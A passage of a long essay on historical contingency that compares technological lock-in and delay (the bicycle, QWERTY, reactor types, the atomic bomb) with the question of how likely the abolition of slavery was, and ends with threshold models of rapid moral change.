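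Wars are a better test because they separate scientists who would otherwise share their results. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose study Clancy also reviews, found that the First World War reduced the share of citations to papers from the enemy side by 85 per cent. The titles of papers from the two sides also became less alike each year until the war ended, so the scientists were moving towards different topics rather than making the same discoveries independently.

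The Cold War lasted longer. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years, and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer, before he found that Soviet mathematicians had done extensive work on such problems. Yet when Borjas and Doran studied what happened once Soviet mathematicians could move to the United States, they found little change in the total number of papers or in citations to them. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have crossed the Iron Curtain anyway, or that mathematicians on both sides may have found them independently. Even a complete separation would have rerun history only from the 1940s, with both sides starting from the same mathematics.

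Multiples alone cannot establish the asymmetry claim, because they also occur in fields where few people expect inevitability. Kelly points out that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two films about an object from space threatening the Earth, came out at about the same time, and that several authors wrote about young wizards before J. K. Rowling published *Harry Potter*. He adds that nobody catalogues such similarities in the arts until a lot of money or fame is involved. Ogburn and Thomas searched only for discoveries and inventions, so their list cannot show that moral ideas arise independently less often. For a fair comparison, historians would have to search as hard for repeated moral ideas as they have for repeated inventions.

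## Technologies that came late, took another form or were refused

Lists of multiple discoveries record what happened once people were looking for something, so they leave out the centuries when an invention was feasible but nobody made it. Crawford (2019), who writes about the history of progress, asks why nobody built a bicycle before the nineteenth century, even though it seems to need no science or brilliant insight.

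Bad roads and competition from horses are common but doubtful explanations for the bicycle's late arrival. People can ride on dirt, and roads improved partly because cyclists campaigned for it. A horse cost more to buy than a bicycle and far more to keep. The German baron Karl von Drais built the first known two-wheeler in 1817. Some writers credit the eruption of Mount Tambora in 1815, which ruined harvests and made horses expensive to feed, but Drais had been working on human-powered vehicles since 1813.

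Materials explain more of the delay. The chain-driven bicycle that John Starley brought out in 1885 probably depended on cheap, precise metal parts, and John Dunlop's inflatable tyres followed three years later. Drais's running machine needed neither. He built it of wood with iron tyres and pushed it along with his feet at up to 12 miles per hour. Roman craftsmen, who built water mills, could probably have made something like it. Inventors of human-powered vehicles before Drais had copied the carriage rather than the horse, and their four-wheeled machines were too heavy to be practical. IEEE Spectrum's *It Took the Bicycle 200 Years to Find Its Way* dates the bicycle's first pedals to 1866, nearly 50 years after Drais found the right shape. The running machine could therefore have come more than a thousand years earlier, but the modern bicycle perhaps only a few decades earlier.

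The flying shuttle is a purer case of delay. It lets a weaver send the thread across the loom by jerking a cord instead of passing the shuttle by hand. John Kay patented it in England in 1733. The economic historian Anton Howes, whom Crawford quotes, points out that Kay added only wood and string to a craft that millions of skilled people had practised for some 5,000 years. Kay also had little to gain. According to the Kay Family Association UK, lawsuits had reduced him to poverty by the time he left for France in 1747, and the famous story of a mob driving him from his home seems to be a Victorian invention.

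Howes argues that people often fail to innovate because it never occurs to them to try. Crawford agrees, but adds that inventors need spare time and customers need spare money. Drais's post as a forest master, for instance, left him free to tinker. Both explanations could also apply to the Mesoamerican craftsmen who put wheels on small figures but, as far as anyone knows, not on carts. The two explanations are hard to separate because most societies before 1700 were poor and also lacked a habit of looking for improvements.

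Even if these cases show only delay, as a defender of inevitability could reply, how much the delay matters depends on the period considered. A delay of 5,000 years counts for little over a million years, but over 10,000 years it gives a Con of 0.5, almost as high as that of the moral change with an even chance of never happening. Treating these cases as delays also means assuming that people will eventually start looking for improvements. If the chance of inventing the flying shuttle had stayed at 1 in 5,000 per year, the invention would have had an 82 per cent chance of taking at least another 1,000 years. The chance probably rose in the eighteenth century because more people were trying to improve things, and that increase may itself have been contingent.

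### Designs that early choices fixed

Even when a technology arrives on time, its design can depend on accidents. In the years after 1867, Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, rearranged the keys of his typewriter so that its typebars would jam less often. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873 and completed what became the QWERTY layout (David 1985, *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*). At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival makers soon had designs without typebars, and some used a layout called the Ideal, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

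David's explanation starts with touch typing, which teachers developed on QWERTY machines in the late 1880s. Offices preferred typewriters that trained typists could use, and typists preferred to learn a layout that many offices had, so each new user made QWERTY more attractive to the next. Manufacturers adapted to the typists because typists could not easily retrain, while manufacturers could move the keys cheaply. This is path dependence, in which early and sometimes accidental steps decide which of several stable results a society reaches.

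David compares it to a Pólya urn. Put one red ball and one black ball in an urn, draw one at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat. Mailler (2023), in *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn*, works out what happens. If j of the first n draws are red, any particular order of those draws has the probability:

j! × (n − j)! / (n + 1)!

There are n! / (j! × (n − j)!) possible orders. Multiplying the two gives 1/(n + 1), whatever j is. After two draws, for example, the urn is equally likely to contain one, two or three red balls. The share of red changes less and less as the urn fills, and is equally likely to settle at any value between 0 and 1.

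Early draws matter so much because the urn starts nearly empty. If it starts with ten balls of each colour instead, the final share of red is between 0.3 and 0.7 in more than 90% of runs.

This urn usually ends with a mixture of colours, but QWERTY took almost the whole market, which requires stronger feedback. Suppose the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of the number of balls of that colour. Starting again with one of each, a first red draw raises the chance of a second to 4/5, and a second raises the chance of a third to 9/10. After the first draw, the chance that every later draw will be the same colour is already 54 per cent.

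Other rules make the starting point irrelevant. If drawing a red ball adds two red and one black, and drawing a black ball adds three red and two black, black settles at about 37 per cent of the urn, even if it starts with a million black balls and one red. Someone who thinks technologies are inevitable expects history to work like this urn, at least for broad capabilities.

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed that sensible buyers can produce the same kind of accident. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), has two types of buyer, R and S, who are equally common and arrive in random order. Each chooses whichever technology, A or B, is better at that moment and keeps it. Both technologies improve as more people adopt them. With invented numbers, and with n_A and n_B for the number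 of earlier adopters, the payoffs might be:

| Buyer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + 0.5 × n_A | 8 + 0.5 × n_B |
| Type S | 8 + 0.5 × n_A | 10 + 0.5 × n_B |

At first R buyers choose A and S buyers choose B, so each purchase raises or lowers A's lead over B by one at random. Once either technology is five ahead, which takes 25 purchases on average, both types of buyer prefer it and its lead can only grow. This is lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. The winner depends on the order in which buyers arrived, so nobody could predict it from the payoffs alone.

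The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose every buyer gets 10 from A plus 1 for each earlier adopter of A, and 8 from B plus 2 for each earlier adopter of B. The first buyer chooses A, and so does every later buyer, even though B would be better than A if each had three adopters. But Arthur also found that two technologies can share a market if their improvements level off.

### Whether lock-in does lasting harm

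David thought QWERTY was the wrong standard. He cited wartime US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's 1932 layout repaid its cost within ten days of full-time work. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior and concluded that it was about as good as any alternative. One problem with the Navy's comparison, according to a post on Yarchive, is that the Navy measured the Dvorak group on its first and last days but averaged the QWERTY group's first four and last four days, which would make the QWERTY group's improvement look smaller. According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, a 1956 government test found QWERTY at least as efficient as Dvorak's layout.

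Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product in a laboratory experiment and found none, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). This is useful evidence, though people in an experiment don't lose years of training when they switch products.

None of this shows that QWERTY was inevitable. The economist Neil Kay used probability theory to test stories about the layout's origins and found strong support for David's arguments (*Separating Myth from Probability*, 2011). Forty keys can be arranged in more than 10^47 ways, and many of those layouts may be about as good as QWERTY. In *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish several forms of path dependence, some of which involve no mistake that anyone could have corrected. On their account, the keyboard's layout was contingent and has lasted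 about 150 years, but the loss from keeping it is small. This supports MacAskill's view that technical standards rarely lock in anything bad.

Designs with larger stakes are a harder test, and Arthur's example is the petrol car. It gained its lead over steam between 1896 and 1898, when a few petrol models were temporarily better. A NASA study in 1970 concluded that a steam engine could weigh about as much as a conventional car engine and cost no more to fuel. If that was right, an early two-year lead helped to fix the design of most cars for a century. But a design study is weak evidence about how millions of steam cars would have performed.

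Nuclear power is the stronger case. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan applied Arthur's ideas to the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water to carry away heat and slow neutrons. Cowan argued that it was inferior to some rival designs but won because the US Navy had developed it for submarines, which gave it a head start when electricity companies began to buy reactors. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors had seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

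Buyers had little evidence about which design was best. The US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) reports that utilities had ordered most of the existing plants before anyone knew what the earliest commercial ones really cost to build and run. Manufacturers also sold 14 plants at a heavy loss, and the low prices encouraged buyers to underestimate the cost of the rest. By the end of 1975, light-water reactors dominated the world market. Britain and France had spent 15 years promoting a gas-cooled design, but the historians quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance* date its last sale to 1967.

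Britain's experience suggests that light water may have won on merit. In the 1960s the British government chose its own Advanced Gas-cooled Reactor over an American light-water design, and Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* notes that this is reputed to be one of the worst decisions a British government has made. Cowan's defenders can reply that a design with few buyers has little chance to improve, as Arthur's model predicts. We can't tell from the evidence which design would have been best after equal investment, but it does suggest that the ability to generate electricity from fission was much less contingent than the type of reactor. The choice of reactor type has lasted for half a century and affects fuel, waste and the risk of accidents, so it matters more than the choice of keyboard layout.

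### Capabilities that people declined to use

Sometimes people know how to make a technology but choose to limit its use. The most famous example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers from 1603 to 1867. Portuguese traders had brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that Japan then turned back to the sword. The shogunate confined gunmaking to licensed smiths and ordered fewer guns. Perrin thought that the samurai, the warrior class, disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman, and that Japan could safely give up guns because it was hard to invade.

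Historians of Japan have challenged much of this. In *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), David Howell describes guns as common farm tools, which villagers used against the boar and deer that ate their crops. Lords also kept guns in their armouries. Japan had no large war between the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38 and the 1850s, so armies had little reason to buy better weapons even if nobody objected to them. The Japanese kept their guns and the skill to make them, but for two centuries they mostly did not improve them or use them in battle. American warships arrived in 1853, and Japanese armies had adopted modern rifles by the end of the 1860s. Perrin's example therefore shows that a peaceful country can go without better weapons for a long time, but not that it can do so once stronger rivals arrive.

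Human reproductive cloning, which would produce a baby with the same nuclear genes as an existing person, was refused more deliberately. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997. Many governments soon banned using the method to make babies, and nearly 30 years later there is no confirmed case of a cloned person. Moral objections are only part of the reason. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and when a team in Shanghai cloned two monkeys in 2018, it had to implant 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers. Few parents would accept such odds, and most people who want a child have better options.

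Research on the underlying method continued. In 2013 scientists in Oregon used it to make human embryos for stem cells, so the refusal covers only one use of the method. The refusal also depends on nearly everyone complying. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, despite a broad scientific consensus against doing so. He later went to prison.

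AI Impacts, a research group, has studied "resisted technological temptations", cases in which people had a strong incentive to pursue a technology but held back. Its cases include geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and trials that infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Katja Grace, one of its founders, also lists vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that contributes to hundreds of thousands of deaths a year. An American rule kept such vaccines out of human trials from the 1970s until the 2000s. Holding back these vaccines did far more harm than doing without cloned babies, and it shows that people can hold back even a valuable technology for decades.

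Lists of refusals have the opposite bias to lists of multiple discoveries, because they consist of cases in which restraint worked. They can also include technologies that people had little incentive to pursue, such as cloning. Most of the modern refusals are less than a century old, which is too recent to tell whether they will last. If a refusal had a 1 per cent chance of ending each year, it would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century but only about a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. A critic of inevitability can answer that the yearly chance could fall as a ban becomes customary or as governments get better at enforcing it. Whether a refusal lasts may then depend on values, so a technology's use could be as contingent as the values that restrain it.

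### The atomic bomb without the Manhattan Project

Large state projects might seem less inevitable than other technologies, because few organisations can afford them. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, cost about 2 billion dollars and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Most of the money went on factories to produce uranium-235 and plutonium. The understanding of the physics was much easier to duplicate, as the six separate discoveries of the four-factor formula suggest.

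Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists in several countries soon saw that it might make a bomb possible. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Britain, calculated that a bomb would need only about a kilogram of uranium-235. Their estimate was much too low, but it helped persuade the British government to take the idea seriously.

No wartime programme other than the Manhattan Project came close to building a bomb. The German army decided in 1942 that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and German physicists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. Japan's small projects failed to separate a useful amount of uranium-235. Britain moved most of its work to North America in 1943, and the Soviet Union had only a modest programme until August 1945. Without the Manhattan Project, it is very unlikely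 that any country would have had a bomb before the war ended.

The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, copied the American plutonium design, which Soviet scientists knew from detailed plans supplied by the spy Klaus Fuchs. The four years between the American and Soviet tests are therefore weak evidence of how long an independent invention would have taken. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated that espionage saved the Soviets one or two years. Hiroshima may have saved them more, because it proved that a bomb would work and led Stalin to give the programme the highest priority. Britain's test in 1952 also drew on the experience of scientists who had worked on the Manhattan Project.

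Without these advantages, the first test would probably have come in the 1950s, perhaps five to fifteen years later than it did. The United States and the Soviet Union would still have been rivals, and reactors built for electricity or submarines would still have produced plutonium. The delay would have been longer if the great powers had been on better terms. The capability was therefore not very contingent, even though the project that first achieved it was enormous.

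The bomb's use in war was much more contingent. The first test was on 16 July 1945, less than a month before Japan announced its surrender. If the project had finished a year later, the war would probably have ended without the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Governments might then have learned what the bomb did to a city only in a later war, perhaps one in which both sides had it, or they might never have used it.

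A ten-year delay in the bomb's arrival is trivial over a million years unless it changes how long civilisation lasts. If the delay changed the chance of a nuclear war from which civilisation could not recover, it could matter for as long as civilisation would otherwise have lasted.

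## Whether the abolition of slavery was likely

The abolition of slavery is MacAskill's main example of a moral change that might never have happened. Estimates he collects in the end notes to *What We Owe The Future* suggest that slaves made up 10 to 20 per cent of the population in many farming societies. He also cites the historian Adam Hochschild, who estimated that well over 75 per cent of humanity was in some form of bondage in the late 1700s. *Reclaiming Moral Capital* treats that figure as the share living in slavery, but Hochschild also counted serfs, peasants legally tied to a lord's land.

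The British campaign began in London in 1787, when twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee to stop the trade in captive Africans. Within a few years, local groups had sent Parliament large numbers of petitions and many families were boycotting slave-grown sugar. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution then held the campaign back, as Wyman-McCarthy recounts, and Parliament did not abolish the trade until 1807. It abolished slavery itself in most of the empire in 1833, though most former slaves had to keep working for their owners as "apprentices" until 1838. France abolished slavery for good in 1848, the United States in 1865, Brazil in 1888, China in 1909 and Saudi Arabia in 1962. No country now permits it, but about 40 million people were in forced labour or forced marriage, according to a 2018 estimate.

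### Why Brown thinks a movement was unlikely

In *Moral Capital* (2006), Brown tries to explain why anyone organised against slavery at all. Moral doubt about slavery can't be the whole explanation, because it dates back to antiquity. Roman legal thinkers held that slavery was contrary to nature but lawful by the custom of nations. In the sixteenth century, the friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the Spanish crown's right to enslave Native Americans. But as Brown told 80,000 Hours, critics before the eighteenth century attacked particular practices in particular places and did not form movements to end slavery everywhere.

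Being enslaved did not necessarily turn people against slavery either. Brown gives the example of princes from what is now Nigeria who traded in slaves, then became captives and ended up in the Americas. They got home by way of England and went back to selling people.

The Quakers, a pacifist Protestant group without priests, were the first community to reject slaveholding consistently. Any Quaker could speak in a meeting, so the majority had no easy way to silence the few who objected to slavery from the 1680s onwards. It also helped that many American Quakers lived in places such as Pennsylvania, where slaves were usually 5 to 10 per cent of the population. They saw slavery around them, but their society did not depend on it. In Barbados, which did depend on it, Quaker objectors had no success. By the 1770s American Quakers were expelling members who kept slaves, but this rule applied only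 to Quakers. When the Americans asked wealthy Quakers in London to lobby Parliament against the slave trade, the Londoners refused.

Brown thinks the American Revolution turned a religious scruple into a public cause. Colonists who resented British taxes claimed natural rights. British writers answered that slaveholders had no right to talk about liberty, and Americans retorted that British ships had brought the slaves. Neither side was proposing to free anyone, but in blaming each other they told the public that slavery was somebody's fault, when most people had thought of it as the way the world worked. If keeping slaves showed bad character, a person, church or nation could show good character by opposing slavery and so win respect, the "moral capital" of Brown's title.

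Losing the war helped abolition in other ways, because some of the British elite began to ask what had gone wrong with the empire, and the planters of the American South no longer had a say in it. Brown also thinks that individuals mattered at this stage, above all Thomas Clarkson, who was the first to imagine a national campaign against the slave trade and worked on almost nothing else until 1807.

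Brown thinks legislation became far more likely once a movement existed. For nearly fifty years the abolitionists kept a lobby going and took advantage of political changes that had little to do with slavery. When the prime minister, William Pitt, died in 1806, the ministry that replaced his included several supporters of abolition. It lasted only about a year, but that was long enough to abolish the slave trade. The Reform Act of 1832 widened the vote and brought in a parliament with weaker ties to slaveholders. If the chance of such an opening had been only 5 per cent a year, a lobby that lasted 50 years would have had a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one.

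The historian Michael Taylor is less confident about the last stage. Two of the leading campaigners, William Wilberforce and Zachary Macaulay, died between 1833 and 1838, and Taylor suggests that emancipation might have stalled if Parliament had not acted by then. In 1824 their colleague Thomas Fowell Buxton would reportedly have been satisfied if slavery ended within seventy years, which would have kept people in Jamaica enslaved until the 1890s. That delay would have been terrible for them, but it would still be an example of timing contingency.

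How likely abolition looks therefore depends on the year from which we imagine rerunning history. Brown sees no trend in the world of 1750 that made abolition likely by 1850. But he thinks that after the American Revolution nobody could go back to treating slavery as no one's responsibility. A rerun from 1790 would probably lead to some attack on slavery, while one from 1750 might not even produce a campaign against it.

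How likely abolition seems also depends on how broadly it is defined. Western European Christians did not enslave other Christians, Islamic law forbade Muslims to enslave other Muslims, and Muslim revivals in West Africa tried to stop the sale of believers to Christian traders. Limits on who could own whom were therefore common. Rulers occasionally went further, and several in China tried to abolish slavery, but it returned under later dynasties. A lasting movement against all slavery seems to have begun only once.

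### MacAskill's hundred reruns

MacAskill told Five Books that he first thought Brown's thesis was "mad" but came to have a lot of sympathy for it. One of his reasons is that people can live with moral inconsistency for a very long time. Many societies outlaw some drugs while allowing alcohol and tobacco, or protect dogs while factory-farming pigs. Liberal countries that had abolished slavery still used conscription and prison labour. A belief in liberty might therefore have coexisted with slavery for centuries.

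MacAskill reportedly thinks it more than 50 per cent likely that, if history were rerun 100 times and reached today's technology each time, between 10 and 90 of the reruns would still have more than 1 per cent of their population in slavery. The range is so wide that it mostly expresses his uncertainty. It includes both the possibility that most such histories abolish slavery and the possibility that we were very lucky that ours did.

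The 1 per cent threshold is also awkward. About 0.5 per cent of the world's population, or 40 million people, are now in forced labour or forced marriage. If the threshold includes illegal bondage, a world with our laws but slightly more than twice as much forced labour and forced marriage would count as still having slavery. Counting the reruns in which slavery was legal would better test whether the moral norm had changed.

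More importantly for a longtermist, a rerun that still has slavery today might abolish it later. Suppose 50 of the 100 reruns still had slavery. If each had a 1 per cent chance of abolishing it in each later year, fewer than one on average would still have it after 500 years. If the chance were 0.1 per cent a year, about 30 would. The same estimate for today could therefore mean that abolition was mainly a matter of timing, or that there was a large chance it would not come for many centuries.

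The historical evidence mostly concerns shorter delays. Brown sees no reason why slavery could not have lasted into the early twentieth century without abolition and emancipation, a delay of at least 70 years for the British colonies. He also thinks the abolition movement might never have occurred. Even without that particular movement, slavery might still have ended. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill called abolition, feminism and democracy huge gains that we could have lost, but he denied that moral progress is in general a random walk.

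### Whether slavery was already dying

Abolition would have been much less surprising if slavery had stopped being profitable. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that profits from slavery had helped to finance British industry. He thought industrial capitalists then turned against slavery because the West Indian colonies were declining and free trade suited Britain better. On this account, abolition was about as likely as industrialisation.

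Seymour Drescher challenged the idea of decline in *Econocide* (1977), arguing that abolition ended a healthy business. In the years before abolition, British colonies grew more sugar than the rest of the world combined. Demand for slaves stayed high elsewhere, and traders took more Africans across the Atlantic between 1821 and 1830 than in any other decade except the 1780s.

Britain also paid a great deal to end slavery. Parliament paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation, about 40 per cent of a year's government spending. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that suppressing the slave trade cost Britain almost 2 per cent of its national income a year for 60 years. A government would probably not spend so much to close a business that was about to fail. Brown adds that he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it was no longer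 profitable.

Few historians now accept that falling profits explain British abolition. Other economic explanations have held up better, including Williams's point about free-market ideas, and Brown grants that by the 1820s a shrinking share of the British elite was committed to slavery. *What We Owe the Past*, an essay critical of effective altruism, criticizes MacAskill for dismissing Williams too quickly. It notes that MacAskill cites the historian Robin Blackburn against the economic explanation, although Blackburn called his findings consistent with a strong version of Williams's thesis. But Blackburn wrote this in a book about how New World slavery developed, and he was discussing how much slavery had contributed to British industry. Slavery could have contributed a lot and still have been profitable when Parliament ended it.

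The Netherlands was rich and commercial, and Drescher noted in *The Long Goodbye* (1994) that it had long been one of the most urban and literate societies in Europe, yet the Dutch never mounted a mass campaign against slavery like the British one. They gave up the slave trade in 1814 under British pressure and did not free the slaves in Suriname and their Caribbean islands until 1863. Commerce and wealth were evidently not enough to create a mass movement. But the Netherlands also industrialised late, so its history fits the theory that such a movement also required industry.

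That theory has some appeal, because antislavery and the Industrial Revolution both began to grow rapidly in the same country within a few decades of each other. Brown thinks historians have not settled how the two were connected. If one caused the other, or both had a common cause, abolition would be more likely in reruns of history that have modern technology.

One argument that industrialisation leads to abolition is that machines make slaves unnecessary and that nobody can force people to do skilled work well. MacAskill replies that farmers in the American South did not widely adopt mechanical harvesting until after the Second World War, and that slaves in ancient Greece worked as craftsmen, bankers and managers. Nazi Germany used about 11 million forced labourers during the Second World War, and at their peak they made up about a quarter of its workforce. Brown points out that owners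 have also wanted slaves for sex, household service, soldiering and display, and these uses don't depend on whether slave labour is efficient in a factory. These replies show that an industrial society could keep slavery, but they don't show that most industrial societies would keep it.

Another suggestion is that people turn against slavery as they become richer and better educated. Brown calls this "demonstrably untrue", because the wealthiest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery and rich imperial powers later oppressed much of Africa and Asia. His examples are good evidence that wealth doesn't guarantee humane values, but weaker evidence about how values change once most people have schooling and a secure income. Modern surveys of values try to measure that change, but no eighteenth-century country had reached that point. Brown thinks a better economic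 argument would start with the middling classes, who had enough money to take part in politics but not enough to own slaves, and who often resented slaveholders.

The historian David Eltis puts more weight on liberal ideas. He argues that once people accept that everybody has rights, consistency pushes them to oppose slavery. Brown answers that Europeans had discussed natural rights for centuries without applying them to enslaved Africans. Independent antislavery movements in several liberal countries would support Eltis. The French arrived at the idea independently, since Montesquieu had criticised slavery in 1748, long before the London committee met. But they partly copied the organisation from London. Jacques Pierre Brissot founded the French abolitionist society after visiting the city and meeting Clarkson.

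### Haiti, slave resistance and war

Enslaved people fought for their own freedom. Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, complains that MacAskill credits moral campaigners, especially the eccentric Quaker Benjamin Lay, and neglects revolution, war and the buying off of slaveholders. MacAskill does not mention Abraham Lincoln or the leaders of the Haitian Revolution, Toussaint Louverture and Jean-Jacques Dessalines.

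The Haitian Revolution began in August 1791, when slaves rose up in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, where about half a million people were enslaved. Two years later, French officials who needed the slaves' help against Spain and Britain declared them free, and in 1794 the government in Paris abolished slavery throughout the French colonies. Napoleon reversed this policy in 1802 and sent an army to retake control. The former slaves defeated the army, and Haiti became independent in 1804, almost thirty years before the British Parliament voted for emancipation.

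The success of the slave revolt in Saint-Domingue depended much more on the revolution in France and the wars that followed than on the London committee, so it could still have happened without Clarkson. But the revolt did not start a wave of similar revolutions, and planters in Cuba and Brazil bought more slaves to meet the demand for sugar and coffee that Saint-Domingue had once supplied. Brown also thinks the violence damaged the reputation of abolitionism in France.

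MacAskill acknowledges that a full history of abolition would cover the many acts of resistance by enslaved people. He leaves most of them out because enslaved people have resisted throughout history, and he wants to explain the more surprising fact that people who benefited from slavery began to attack it. This is a reasonable way to investigate why a movement began in Britain in the 1780s, but a poor way to estimate how likely abolition was, because an unsurprising cause can still be decisive. Enslaved people almost always wanted to be free, but their chances of winning freedom changed with wars, weapons and divisions among their owners.

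Resistance by enslaved people also influenced Parliament. A large rebellion in Jamaica over Christmas 1831 helped persuade members that slavery was a danger to the colonies. Schmon argues in *Abolition* that Caribbean uprisings and humanitarian campaigns together began the end of slavery. This account fits 1833 well but is less convincing for the founding of the London committee, which first met four years before the rising in Saint-Domingue, although Jamaica had already had a major revolt in 1760.

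The American Civil War led to freedom for about four million slaves, while the British act of 1833 applied to about 800,000. Lincoln went to war to preserve the Union, and emancipation became a war aim only later. But the Southern states would not have seceded without decades of conflict over slavery, and Brown thinks that once slavery had become a permanent political issue in Britain and the United States, some kind of crisis was coming.

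Russia ended serfdom without a mass campaign. Tsar Alexander II freed more than 20 million privately owned serfs in 1861, partly because defeat in the Crimean War had convinced him that Russia was falling behind its rivals. Serfdom was not identical to slavery, and Russia's decision was not independent of abolition elsewhere, because its reformers knew that western Europe had already abandoned both. Still, the case suggests that a ruler can end bondage on a vast scale to strengthen the state, and competition between states would probably arise in many alternative histories.

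Slavery could have ended in several ways, so removing the British campaign would have delayed abolition in some places without preventing it. The worldwide ban, however, probably depended on British antislavery more than abolition in any one country did. Haitian rebels, American generals and a Russian tsar each ended bondage in one territory, while Britain used its navy, treaties and bribes to make other countries give up the slave trade.

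### The movements that followed

Antislavery may also have made other moral changes more likely. Brown says the nineteenth-century campaign for women's rights came directly out of the antislavery movement. Elizabeth Cady Stanton and Lucretia Mott, who helped organise the Seneca Falls women's rights convention in 1848, had met eight years earlier at an antislavery convention in London that refused to seat women as delegates. Brown also thinks opposition to whipping slaves contributed to the turn against flogging in the Royal Navy.

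His claim about gay rights is more limited. He thinks the American civil rights movement made gay rights more likely, but that they could have come without it. He does not claim that antislavery led directly to gay rights. He also expects that women would have made some progress towards equality without antislavery. Mary Wollstonecraft argued for women's equality in *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792), before abolition succeeded.

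If antislavery did raise the chances of later reforms, its value includes part of theirs. Suppose women's rights had a 90 per cent chance of succeeding by today with an antislavery movement and a 70 per cent chance without one. Antislavery would then account for 20 percentage points of that chance. But the later reforms would not be separate evidence that moral change is contingent, because they all partly depended on antislavery. The reforms could also have happened in a different order, with women or industrial workers winning their rights first and showing the opponents of slavery how to campaign.

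Brown compared abolition with technology only briefly, telling 80,000 Hours that, looking back, he finds industrial development less surprising than the challenge to slavery and its end. Because he specialises in abolition, his view gives some support to the claim that moral change is more contingent than technological change. But his main reason for calling antislavery contingent is that it had no real precedent and nothing comparable existed at the time. The same is true of the Industrial Revolution, which also began in one country and spread from there. Brown may still be right, but he would need a further reason to think that industrialisation would have been more likely than antislavery to arise elsewhere.

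### How much one case can tell

Abolition spread around the world in what was essentially a single wave, so we have a sample of one. That is enough to refute the claim that economic interest always determines the outcome, because Britain gave up a profitable institution at great cost, partly for moral reasons. It is much weaker evidence about how often slavery would have been abolished if history had gone differently.

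The estimated chance of an abolition movement depends on how long one had been possible. Written evidence of slavery goes back roughly 5,000 years, and one lasting movement in that time suggests a chance of about 1 in 5,000 per year. At that rate, a world that missed the British campaign would have an 82 per cent chance of going at least another 1,000 years without a movement. But perhaps a mass campaign only became possible around 1700, when Britain had newspapers, cheap printing and a powerful parliament to petition. One movement in roughly a century suggests a chance of about 1 in 100 per year, and the probability of another 1,000 years without one falls to about 1 in 23,000.

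The same choice between a long and a short period arises with the flying shuttle, which weavers also went without for about 5,000 years. Using the long period for abolition and the short one for the shuttle would create a difference that the evidence doesn't support. Comparing abolition, which MacAskill chose partly because it was surprising, with an ordinary invention would do the same.

More time might have shown whether abolition was likely without the British campaign, but the campaign's success ended the chance to find out. After 1807, British diplomats, warships and campaigners reached many of the places where a separate movement might have begun.

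## Rapid moral revolutions: duelling, foot-binding and same-sex marriage

Abolition took well over a century to spread around the world, but societies have sometimes changed what they condemn, permit or honour within a few decades. British gentlemen gave up duelling in the 1840s, and Chinese families stopped binding their daughters' feet in the first half of the twentieth century. Americans opposed same-sex marriage by more than two to one in 1996 and supported it by more than two to one in 2022. When a long-standing norm collapses this quickly, it may look as if the norm was always fragile or its collapse was inevitable.

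### Why a norm can collapse suddenly

People often follow a custom partly because others do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. He imagines 100 people who might riot, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2. Eventually all 100 riot. But if the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first rioter.

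The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would probably describe one as a mob of radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. More generally, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share who have joined by step t. Then:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

If 60 per cent have joined, for example, the share at the next step is the share of people with thresholds of 60 per cent or lower. The process stops when F(r) = r, which happens at 100 per cent in the first crowd and at 1 per cent in the second.

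A custom can therefore survive even if most people would gladly give it up, and a tiny change can end it. In the example, the outcome depends on one person, but Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that this sensitivity often disappears when people behave a little unpredictably. They simulated crowds of 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When people always followed their thresholds, almost everyone joined in about a quarter of the crowds, and the rest stalled. When people acted against their thresholds about 3 per cent of the time, virtually every crowd joined within 25 steps.

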